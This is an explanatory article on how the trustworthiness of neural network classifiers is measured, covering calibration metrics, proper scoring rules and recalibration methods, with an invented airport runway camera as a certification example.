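# Measuring the trustworthiness of neural networks: metrics, uncertainty estimates and their use in certification

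## What is being measured, and the terms needed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers also return a number between 0 and 1, which people commonly read as the chance that the label is right. Researchers who work on the trustworthiness of neural networks study how far such numbers, and the scores that engineers build from them, justify relying on a network.

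In an invented example, a camera stands beside the runway of a regional airport, and a network labels each image "occupied" or "clear". Controllers would see the label when deciding whether an aircraft may land. An aviation authority approving this system would want to know how often the label is "clear" with a vehicle on the runway, which is dangerous. It would also want to know how often the label is "occupied" with nothing there, which is a nuisance at first but becomes more serious if controllers begin to ignore the label. The authority would want both rates for night, rain and low sun as well as for the average day. It would also ask whether the output marks doubtful answers, so that controllers know when to look out of the window, and who besides the vendor has checked all this.

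The number beside the label seems relevant to most of these questions, but how much it helps answer them depends on how it was produced.

### From an image to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each label, called a logit. Logits have no unit and can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K, for K labels, into numbers that sum to 1:

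$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The network's answer is the label with the largest value, and that largest value is what Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call its confidence. (Statistical confidence, the strength of a claim that someone draws from a sample, is a different thing.)

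If the runway network produces a logit of 4 for "occupied" and 1 for "clear", softmax gives "occupied" a confidence of 0.95. Doubling every logit the network produces would raise this confidence to 0.998 without changing any of its answers or mistakes, because the larger logit would still be larger. Halving the original logits would also leave the answers unchanged, but would lower the confidence to 0.82. At most one of these three confidences can match how often the network is right on images like this one, and the softmax formula does not determine which, if any, does.

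Training gives some reason to expect softmax values to resemble frequencies, but it does not guarantee that they will, so the match has to be measured. Developers usually train a classifier by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the softmax value for the correct label. Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that the expected penalty is smallest exactly when the softmax values equal the true probabilities of the labels given the input. That result describes an ideal minimum over all possible images, whereas a real network has a finite training set. Once the network labels nearly all of that set correctly, the penalty can keep falling simply because the confidence rises.

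With only two labels, the larger softmax value can never drop below 0.5. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a materials science paper that compares networks with different numbers of labels, calls the softmax output a "pseudo probability" and rescales it so that one divided by the number of labels becomes zero. Without such a correction, a picture taken by the runway camera with its lens cap on is still labelled "occupied" or "clear" with a confidence of at least 0.5, because "neither" is not one of the labels.

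Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14 and 11 give the same top probability, 0.95, as logits of 4 and 1, so the overall height of the logits is lost. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loss with two pictures from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. ResNet-56, an image classifier, labelled one picture correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It mislabelled the other with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the right label 27th. A score that keeps the height of the logits (in essence, the logarithm of the denominator in the formula above) was 32.49 for the easy picture and 14.08 for the hard one. This is a single chosen pair, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

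*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on real digits that it got wrong. These numbers are useless as probabilities, but confidence can still rank answers fairly well. If one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random from the digit test, the right one has the higher confidence about 97% of the time. On CIFAR-100, it does so 87% of the time.

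### Relying on an answer and relying on a network

A controller with one image and one label wants to know how far to rely on that "clear", while the authority wants to know how far anyone should rely on the network at this airport over the next several years. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) applies the same distinction to distrust, which can concern a system's performance in general or one instance of it.

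A network's overall reliability can differ from its reliability on a single image. A network that errs once in 100,000 images may still return a score of only 0.55 on the image in front of the controller, who should then go and look. A bad network may still be right about an easy image, such as an empty runway at noon.

They also depend on each other, which is probably why writers conflate them. A confidence of 0.95 is informative to the controller only if somebody has gathered many images on which this network returned about 0.95 and counted how many of the answers were right. That count is evidence about the network under the conditions in which the images were taken. Conversely, the authority could approve a network that gives a fair number of bad answers, provided that the output marks them as doubtful and a person deals with them.

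### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is also confused with trustworthiness. According to the summary of philosophy and psychology in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of that other party. Both depend on the task. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) found that AI research uses both concepts and that work in software engineering rarely distinguishes them. Even Guo and colleagues write that good confidence estimates help "to establish trustworthiness with the user", where the correct word is "trust".

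Trustworthiness is the property of a system that justifies relying on it for a stated use. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) builds that use into its definition by calling a model trustworthy to a given contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract. A person trusts the model if they perceive it as trustworthy and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and the paper tests this by asking whether some change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. If the controllers would rely on the runway network just as much after any worse network replaced it behind the same display, their trust in the original is unwarranted, however good that network is.

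*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes overtrust, where users rely on a system that does not deserve it, and undertrust, where they reject one that is safe and reliable. Following the researchers Lee and See, it calls the middle ground "calibrated trust", a state in which users' confidence matches what the system can do. Calibrated trust is a property of users, whereas the calibration of a network is the agreement between its confidence and how often its answers are right. Either can exist without the other. For example, users may ignore a well-calibrated confidence score or rely on a poorly calibrated one.

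Philosophers also disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it, a question that *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* discusses. The certification authority can leave this question open because it only has to justify relying on the machine.

### How the standards define it

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish a vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022), numbered TS 5723. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This is a relation between a system and what certain people expect of it rather than a quantity, so the same runway network could be trustworthy for counting daily movements and untrustworthy for clearing landings.

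The notes to the definition list fifteen characteristics as examples, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability. According to the notes, which of them apply depends on the sector, the product and the data. "Verifiable" includes measurable, but the things measured are the characteristics, and the vocabulary defines few of them as quantities. ISO/IEC define only accuracy as a "measure". Quality is a degree, usability an extent, and most of the others are abilities, properties or states. Reliability, for instance, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and someone else has to supply the requirement, the time and the conditions. The vocabulary is still current, though ISO/IEC are reviewing it.

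*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. Validity and reliability are the basis for the rest, because a system without them cannot count as trustworthy. NIST describes trustworthiness as "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and says that people should use their judgment to choose the metrics and threshold values for each characteristic. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict, as when a more accurate model is harder to interpret, and that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without resolving it. NIST gives no rule for combining the seven into one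 number, so researchers who propose a single trust score have had to devise their own.

That chapter belongs to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide now under revision. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The basic scheme looks likely to survive, since NIST still uses the framework's trustworthiness characteristics in an April 2026 concept note for operators of critical infrastructure.

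So neither body defines trustworthiness as a quantity that can be measured directly in a network. Engineers can measure particular attributes under particular conditions, and someone must then argue from those measurements that the network can be trusted for its intended use.

### Terms for uncertainty and approval

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. For example, four dark pixels at the far end of the runway at dusk may be a parked tug or a wet patch, and a network trained on a million more images still could not tell which from those pixels alone.

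*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more suitable data could reduce it. For example, if all the training images were taken between April and September, the network's answers about a snow-covered runway have epistemic uncertainty that winter images would help reduce.

A confidence of 0.55 looks the same in both cases, although the dusk problem requires a better camera and the snow problem requires more data. High confidence does not rule out epistemic uncertainty either. Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that rescaling the logits, a common way to correct confidence, does not address this uncertainty.

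*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those its developers trained and tested it on. Fresh paint on the runway or a replacement camera with a different lens would cause it.

The *operational design domain* is the stated conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues borrow the term from the car industry in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* and extend it to AI in general. For the runway network, the conditions might be a particular camera and runway, daylight, visibility above three kilometres and no snow.

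*Assurance* means giving other people good grounds to accept a system for a stated use. It usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that the system is safe.

*Certification* is a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated requirements. It covers only those requirements. Denzel and colleagues, who drew more than 230 certification objectives from 38 documents, describe metrics for uncertainty as less widely established than those for performance or robustness.

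### Why accuracy on a test set does not settle it

A simpler approach is to run the network on labelled images that were not used in training and count how many it gets right. Suppose two vendors each offer a runway network, and the authority tests both on the same 10,000 images. Each gets 9,800 right, an accuracy of 98%.

Network A gives every answer a confidence of 0.98. Network B gives 9,500 of its answers a confidence of 0.99 or more, and 10 of these are wrong. It gives the remaining 500 less than 0.9, and 190 of these are wrong. If controllers check every answer below 0.9 and catch the mistakes, network B is left with 10 errors in 9,500 answers, or one in 950. The same rule would flag none of network A's answers. Controllers could check 500 of them at random, but they would expect to find only 10 of the errors, and one in 50 of the unchecked answers would still be wrong.

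| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 10,000 images | 98% | 98% |
| Answers below 0.9 confidence | 0 | 500 |
| Errors among those answers | 0 | 190 |
| Errors left if controllers check 500 answers | about 190 | 10 |

Network A's number is 0.98 every time, and 98% of its answers are right, so the number is accurate but gives no information about which answers are right. Guo and colleagues write that a classifier in a real decision system should also indicate when it is likely to be wrong, which Network A's number cannot do. Their examples are a car that falls back on other sensors when its obstacle detector's confidence is low, and a diagnostic network that passes the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low.

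A network can also score high accuracy without detecting any vehicles. If the runway is occupied in one image out of 100, a network that always returns "clear" is 99% accurate, which is higher than either vendor's accuracy. The mix of images in the test therefore has to resemble the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Even then, testers have to count missed vehicles separately from false alarms.

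The test set may also share the faults of the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier (a support vector machine, an older technique than today's neural networks) that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held out from training. It was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so relying on these words also raised the test accuracy. NIST asks for accuracy figures to come with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Such a test set would have helped here if someone had known what to look for.

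The same doubt applies to network B. Its 190 flagged errors come from the same 10,000 images, and if none of those images showed snow, the test gives no reason to expect that the network will report low confidence when it makes mistakes in snow.

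## Calibration: whether confidence matches how often the network is right

Network A returned a confidence of 0.98 for every image and got 98% of them right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on that test. In general, a network is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives at a confidence of p, a share p are right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

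where Ŷ is the network's answer, Y is the right label and P̂ is the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer given with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong confidence. Calibration also depends on the population of images from which the groups are drawn, so a network that is calibrated on summer images from one camera may lose its calibration when conditions change.

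Testers cannot check calibration exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a test of 10,000 images may contain only one answer with a confidence of 0.8137. They therefore pool answers with similar confidence.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts the network's answers by confidence into intervals between 0 and 1, called bins. For each bin, the tester plots the share of right answers against the average confidence. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because fewer answers are right than the confidence implies, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few images.

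The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For M bins and n answers, of which n_m fall in bin m:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence:

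| Answers | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.055, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5.5 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. Neither measure shows whether confidence is too high or too low. If the network were right every time at confidence 0.95 and 90% of the time at confidence 0.80, the ECE would still be 0.055, although a controller would much prefer that network.

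An ECE of 0 is also easy to get. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always returns a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0, yet its confidence is as uninformative as network A's. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can roughly calibrate any classifier by discarding its outputs and always returning the label frequencies from held-out data. A vendor who reports only a low ECE has therefore not shown that the confidence is useful to a controller.

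### How far to believe a measured ECE

If a network is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, a sample of 100 answers at that confidence will rarely contain exactly 90 right ones. By the binomial distribution, the observed share of right answers will differ from 0.9 by about 0.024 on average, so a tester should expect an ECE of about 0.024 even from a network with no calibration error.

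More data reduces the gap expected by chance only if it puts more answers in each bin. With 1,000 such answers in one bin, the expected gap falls to about 0.008. If the tester spreads the same 1,000 answers over ten bins of 100, the expected gap in each bin is about 0.024. The ECE is then again about 0.024, because it averages absolute values and the gaps can't cancel. In the three-row example above, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.015, well below the measured 0.055.

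Using fewer bins causes the opposite error. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 88% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 82% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it shows no gap, although the confidence is off by 0.06 in each half. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. It also proves that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

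They checked how much this matters on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a network called VGG16 that had an accuracy of 64.3%. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 to choose the bins and measured the error on 25,000 more. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the actual error was at least twice that. Their main measure squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, but they report the same pattern for ECE.

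The squared version can be corrected for chance. In each group of answers with the same confidence, the tester subtracts a(1 − a)/(k − 1) from the squared gap, where a is the observed share of right answers and k is the number of answers. In the example of 100 answers at 0.9, the squared gap averages 0.0009 by chance and the correction also averages 0.0009, so the corrected estimate averages zero. The formula comes from meteorology. Kumar and colleagues proved that the corrected estimate needs a number of samples proportional to the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected estimate needs a number proportional to the number of bins. For the ordinary ECE, they offered only a heuristic correction. Correcting for chance does not recover differences that were averaged out within a bin.

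The chance part also depends on how accurate the network is. At an accuracy of 0.5, the expected gap for 100 answers would be about 0.040 instead of 0.024, so comparing networks by ECE tends to favor the more accurate one. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with a set of related image classifiers. After recalibration, ECE and classification error had an almost linear relationship, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated.

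*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) adds that bins of equal width suit neural networks badly. Most answers have a confidence close to 1, so one or two bins out of 10 or 20 often determine the score. The paper recommends adaptive bins, whose edges are set so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. It also compares how different calibration metrics ranked ten networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark of small images, the average rank correlation between metrics was between about 0.43 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On handwritten digits it was between about 0.11 and 0.35. Whether one network appears better calibrated than another may therefore depend on the metric.

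Even with unlimited data and no bins, a tiny change in a network's outputs can change its ECE greatly. If half of all images show an occupied runway and a network always returns a probability of 0.5 for "occupied", its ECE is 0, although its output is useless. If it instead returns 0.499 for every occupied runway and 0.501 for every clear one, no output has moved by more than 0.001, but the ECE rises to about 0.5, because the runway is always occupied at 0.499 and never at 0.501.

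*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposed instead measuring how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In this example that distance is at most 0.001. Unfortunately, predictions and outcomes alone do not determine the distance, as *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) recounts. It also credits Błasiok and colleagues with several other measures that stay within known bounds of the distance and change smoothly. These behave better in theory, but most papers still report ECE. To interpret an ECE, a reader needs to know at least the number of answers, the number of bins and how the tester placed the bin edges.

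### Top answers, classes and subgroups

The ECE described so far covers only the network's top answer, but for a controller, calling an occupied runway "clear" is more dangerous than calling a clear one "occupied". Suppose the network gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95. Of these, 500 are "occupied", all of them right, and 500 are "clear", of which 450 are right. In total 950 are right, so top-answer calibration is perfect. Yet the "clear" answers are wrong 10% of the time, twice the 5% implied by their confidence.

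*Classwise* calibration catches this by checking the probability for each class separately and then averaging over classes. It also covers the probabilities below the top one. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The 10% may matter most to the doctor, but top-answer ECE uses only the 50%. Full calibration, the strictest version, requires the whole list of probabilities to match the label frequencies among all inputs that receive that list. With many classes, this is practically impossible to check by counting because hardly any two inputs receive the same list.

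The choice between these versions can reverse a result. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning, which replaces each output with the observed frequency in its bin. They did this once with all classes pooled and once class by class:

| Measured on ImageNet by Nixon and colleagues | No recalibration | Pooled binning | Binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
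| Classwise ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Each binning method looks best on the measure that resembles it. Pooled binning removes more than three quarters of the error measured by ordinary ECE, but only about a fifth of the classwise error. Binning by class is worse than doing nothing on ordinary ECE, but the best of the three options on the classwise measure. A measure's name also doesn't reliably show what was computed. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that the widely used code for the static calibration error, one of Nixon and colleagues' classwise measures, computes a different quantity from the one their paper defines.

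*Subgroup* calibration means that confidence matches how often the network is right within each group of inputs. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 answers at 0.95 come from daytime images and 784 of them (98%) are right, while 166 of the 200 night answers (83%) are right. The total is still 950, but the network is slightly underconfident by day and badly overconfident at night. Multicalibration, which comes from work on fairness that Kumar and colleagues cite, extends this to large families of overlapping subgroups. The obvious subgroups for the authority are night, rain and low sun, which it already asked about. However, each further split leaves fewer answers in each bin, which makes the gaps due to chance larger.

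### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. The two common ones are the Brier score and the log loss. For a single answer with confidence p, let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log loss is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. Lower is better for both, and a tester averages them over all answers. (For classifiers with many labels, the usual versions score the probabilities of the labels themselves.)

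To see that the Brier score is proper, let q be the true probability of being right. A stated confidence of p then has an expected score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30. The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score, because stating 0.7 would give 0.42 on average and stating 1 only 0.30, so a network could improve its score by exaggerating its confidence.

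The two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and log loss, treat confident mistakes very differently. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.999 has a Brier score of 0.998 and a log loss of 6.9. At 0.9999, the Brier score hardly changes, but the log loss rises to 9.2. At exactly 1, the log loss is infinite. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because one such answer can dominate the average log loss. In a safety application, the authority may most want to know about that answer, which is a reason to look at both scores.

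The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and some algebra pulls the two apart. Group the answers by confidence. Let w_k be the share of answers in group k, p_k their confidence, a_k the share of them that are right, and a the overall accuracy. Within one group, adding and subtracting a_k inside the square gives

$$\text{average of }(p_k - y)^2 = (p_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

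because the cross term averages to zero. The last term is the spread of right and wrong answers within the group. Averaged over groups, it equals the total spread a(1 − a) minus the spread between groups:

$$\sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k) = a(1-a) - \sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2$$

Putting the two together gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

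Reliability is the squared calibration error, so here, confusingly, a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. (It has nothing to do with the aleatoric and epistemic kinds.)

In the example of 1,000 answers, the overall accuracy is 0.78. Reliability is 0.004, resolution is 0.016 and uncertainty is 0.172, which gives a Brier score of 0.160. The classifier that always returns 0.7 has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Its Brier score is therefore 0.21, which is worse than 0.160 even though its ECE is perfect.

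The two runway networks differ in the same way. Both are 98% accurate, so their uncertainty is 0.0196. Network A has no resolution. If network B's answers form just two groups, with confidence above and below 0.9, its resolution is about 0.0068, roughly a third of the uncertainty. The controllers were benefiting from this resolution when they checked the flagged images.

A Brier score alone does not show whether a network is calibrated. Perfect recalibration of the 1,000 answers would lower their score only from 0.160 to 0.156, and a slightly more accurate network could score below 0.156 while being badly overconfident. Berta and colleagues therefore compare scores before and after recalibration. A function applied only to the network's outputs cannot add information about which answers are right, so any fall in the score must come from better calibration. The score also rises if the function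 destroys resolution. They rank recalibration methods by this difference and report ECE only as a diagnostic.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Recalibration adjusts the outputs of a finished network without retraining it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into common use for this purpose, works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled images that the network did not see in training, and leave the weights alone from here on.
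2. Run the network on these images and store the logits.
3. Find the single positive number T, called the temperature, for which the logits divided by T give the lowest log loss on these images.
4. In use, divide every logit by T before applying softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Halving the logits, which lowered the confidence for the earlier runway image from 0.95 to 0.82, is the same as using a temperature of 2. As T grows, the confidence approaches one divided by the number of labels. Because T is the only number to fit, the search takes a fraction of a second, and a few thousand images are usually enough.

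Temperature scaling never changes the network's answers, so accuracy stays the same. With two labels, it also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by T keeps them in order. If controllers check the 500 images with the lowest confidence, they will check the same 500 before and after scaling. Scaling does change which images fall below a fixed threshold such as 0.9.

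With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. An image with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and one with logits of 1.2, 0 and −20 has 0.77. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.58 and 0.65, because the higher temperature shifts probability to two other labels for the first image and to effectively only one for the second.

Platt scaling is older and applies to two labels. It takes one score z for the label "occupied" (the difference between the two logits will do), fits two numbers a and b by log loss on the held-out images, and returns

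$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

as the new probability of "occupied". Setting b to 0 and a to 1/T gives temperature scaling. The extra number b shifts all the scores in one direction, which helps if the network favours one label. It can also change answers. A score of −0.5 gives "occupied" a probability of 0.38, so the label is "clear". With a at 1 and b at 1 the probability becomes 0.62 and the label flips. Accuracy can therefore go up or down. As long as a is positive, the images keep their order from least to most likely to be occupied.

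For more than two labels, Guo and colleagues tried replacing the single number a with one number per class (vector scaling) or a full matrix (matrix scaling). On a 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and vector scaling did equally well. Matrix scaling raised ECE to 25.5% because it had to fit thousands of numbers on 5,000 images. Temperature scaling was the best method overall on their six vision benchmarks, though not in every case. It did not improve ECE on Reuters news articles, where ECE was already 0.85%.

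Neither method can separate two images that have the same logits, even if one is harder to classify. A single temperature is also fitted to all the held-out images together, so it cannot correct a network that is underconfident by day and overconfident by night. Most of those images probably come from daytime, so the fit will favour the day. The recalibrated outputs are hard to verify because they still vary continuously. Kumar and colleagues suggest fitting a scaling function and then rounding its outputs to a limited set of values, so that a tester can count the right answers at each value. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class, this gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning.

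### Are deep networks overconfident?

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-label tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this no longer held. In their best-known comparison, on CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.9%. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, was far more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, with confidence well above accuracy. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where LeNet had an ECE of 3.0% and ResNet-110 had 4.6%. Across their vision and text tasks, ECE was mostly between 4% and 10%.

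To look for causes, they varied one feature of the networks at a time. ECE grew with depth and width. It was higher with batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the values inside the network in a stable range during training, and lower with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these features caused the miscalibration, but they observed a plausible mechanism. Late in the training of one network, the error rate on test images improved from 29% to 27% while the log loss got worse, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

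Four years later, Minderer and colleagues at Google tested the conclusion many people had drawn from this, that larger and more accurate networks are more overconfident. They released measurements on 180 models from 16 families, and their main comparison on ImageNet used 40,000 images for testing and 10,000 for fitting the temperature. Two of the newer families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate than the networks of 2017 and better calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture designed for language. Neither family uses the sliding filters of convolutional networks like ResNet.

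Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher ECE, but the effect was small. The larger of two Vision Transformers had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller. Minderer and colleagues also calculated the losses such pairs would cause a user who could decline to use low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. In nearly all practical cases, the more accurate model caused smaller losses despite its worse calibration. Training on up to 300 times as many images had no consistent effect on ECE, so they suspected that architecture matters more than size.

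The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was clearly underconfident, an exception to the general tendency towards slight overconfidence. It was also the only family in the study whose developers had used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right label to all the others during training, so the network learns to be less sure.

Underconfidence has since turned up more widely. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet. The newer ones were more accurate and had higher ECE, but their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Most of the error disappeared with one temperature:

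| Network and test | Measured by | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.016 |

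Both papers used 15 bins, but Guo and colleagues made the bins equally wide, while Hekler and colleagues put the same number of answers in each. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

Hekler and colleagues present their result as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, but I would not conclude much from six networks, with only one trained version of each.

 

They did not investigate causes, but they list architecture, the scale of pretraining and regularisation during training as candidates. Label smoothing is a plausible cause, given what Minderer and colleagues saw in EfficientNet, but nobody has isolated its effect here. The "current-generation" networks date from 2021 to 2023.

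The claim that image classifiers are systematically overconfident is out of date as a generalization, but it still appears in recent work. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, describes modern deep networks as "systematically overconfident" and cites Guo and colleagues.

The largest recent comparison of recalibration methods, by Berta and colleagues, covers nearly 2,000 pairs of model and dataset, most of them with tabular data rather than images. In its 20 vision experiments with several classes, the unadjusted network beat, on average, fewer than a fifth of the recalibration methods on Brier score, so recalibration still helps. These experiments are not an independent check on Hekler and colleagues, who supplied the newer vision predictions. Structured matrix scaling, which adds penalties to matrix scaling to prevent overfitting, ranked first and did clearly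 better than plain temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues invented that method, but they have published their data and code for others to check. Methods based on binning often lowered ECE but worsened the Brier score.

Results on medical images may be more relevant to the runway authority than anything on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. On these tasks the convolutional networks, old and new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, and recalibration helped less on three of the four tasks than it had on ImageNet. A runway camera also produces a narrow range of similar images with few labels. A vendor therefore cannot use an architecture's ImageNet results to predict whether its confidence will be too high or too low at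 this airport, and has to measure it there.

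## Methods that estimate a network's uncertainty

Recalibration adjusts the confidence of one trained network, but the vendor could have obtained many others from the same images. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so a different random seed would have produced different weights with nearly the same accuracy. All these networks would return similar probabilities for a runway on a clear summer day, but they might disagree about a runway under snow, which the training set hardly covers.

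Suppose the vendor trains five networks that differ only in their seed. For one snowy image they give "clear" probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.20. With only the first network, the controller would see a confidence of 0.99 and could not know that two of the other four seeds would have produced networks that favour "occupied". The average of the five is 0.68, which is low enough that the controller would go to the window.

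### The Bayesian average

Bayesian statistics extends this average from five networks to every possible setting of the weights, counting each one according to how plausible it is given the training data. Let w stand for all the weights, D for the training data, x for a new image and y for a label:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

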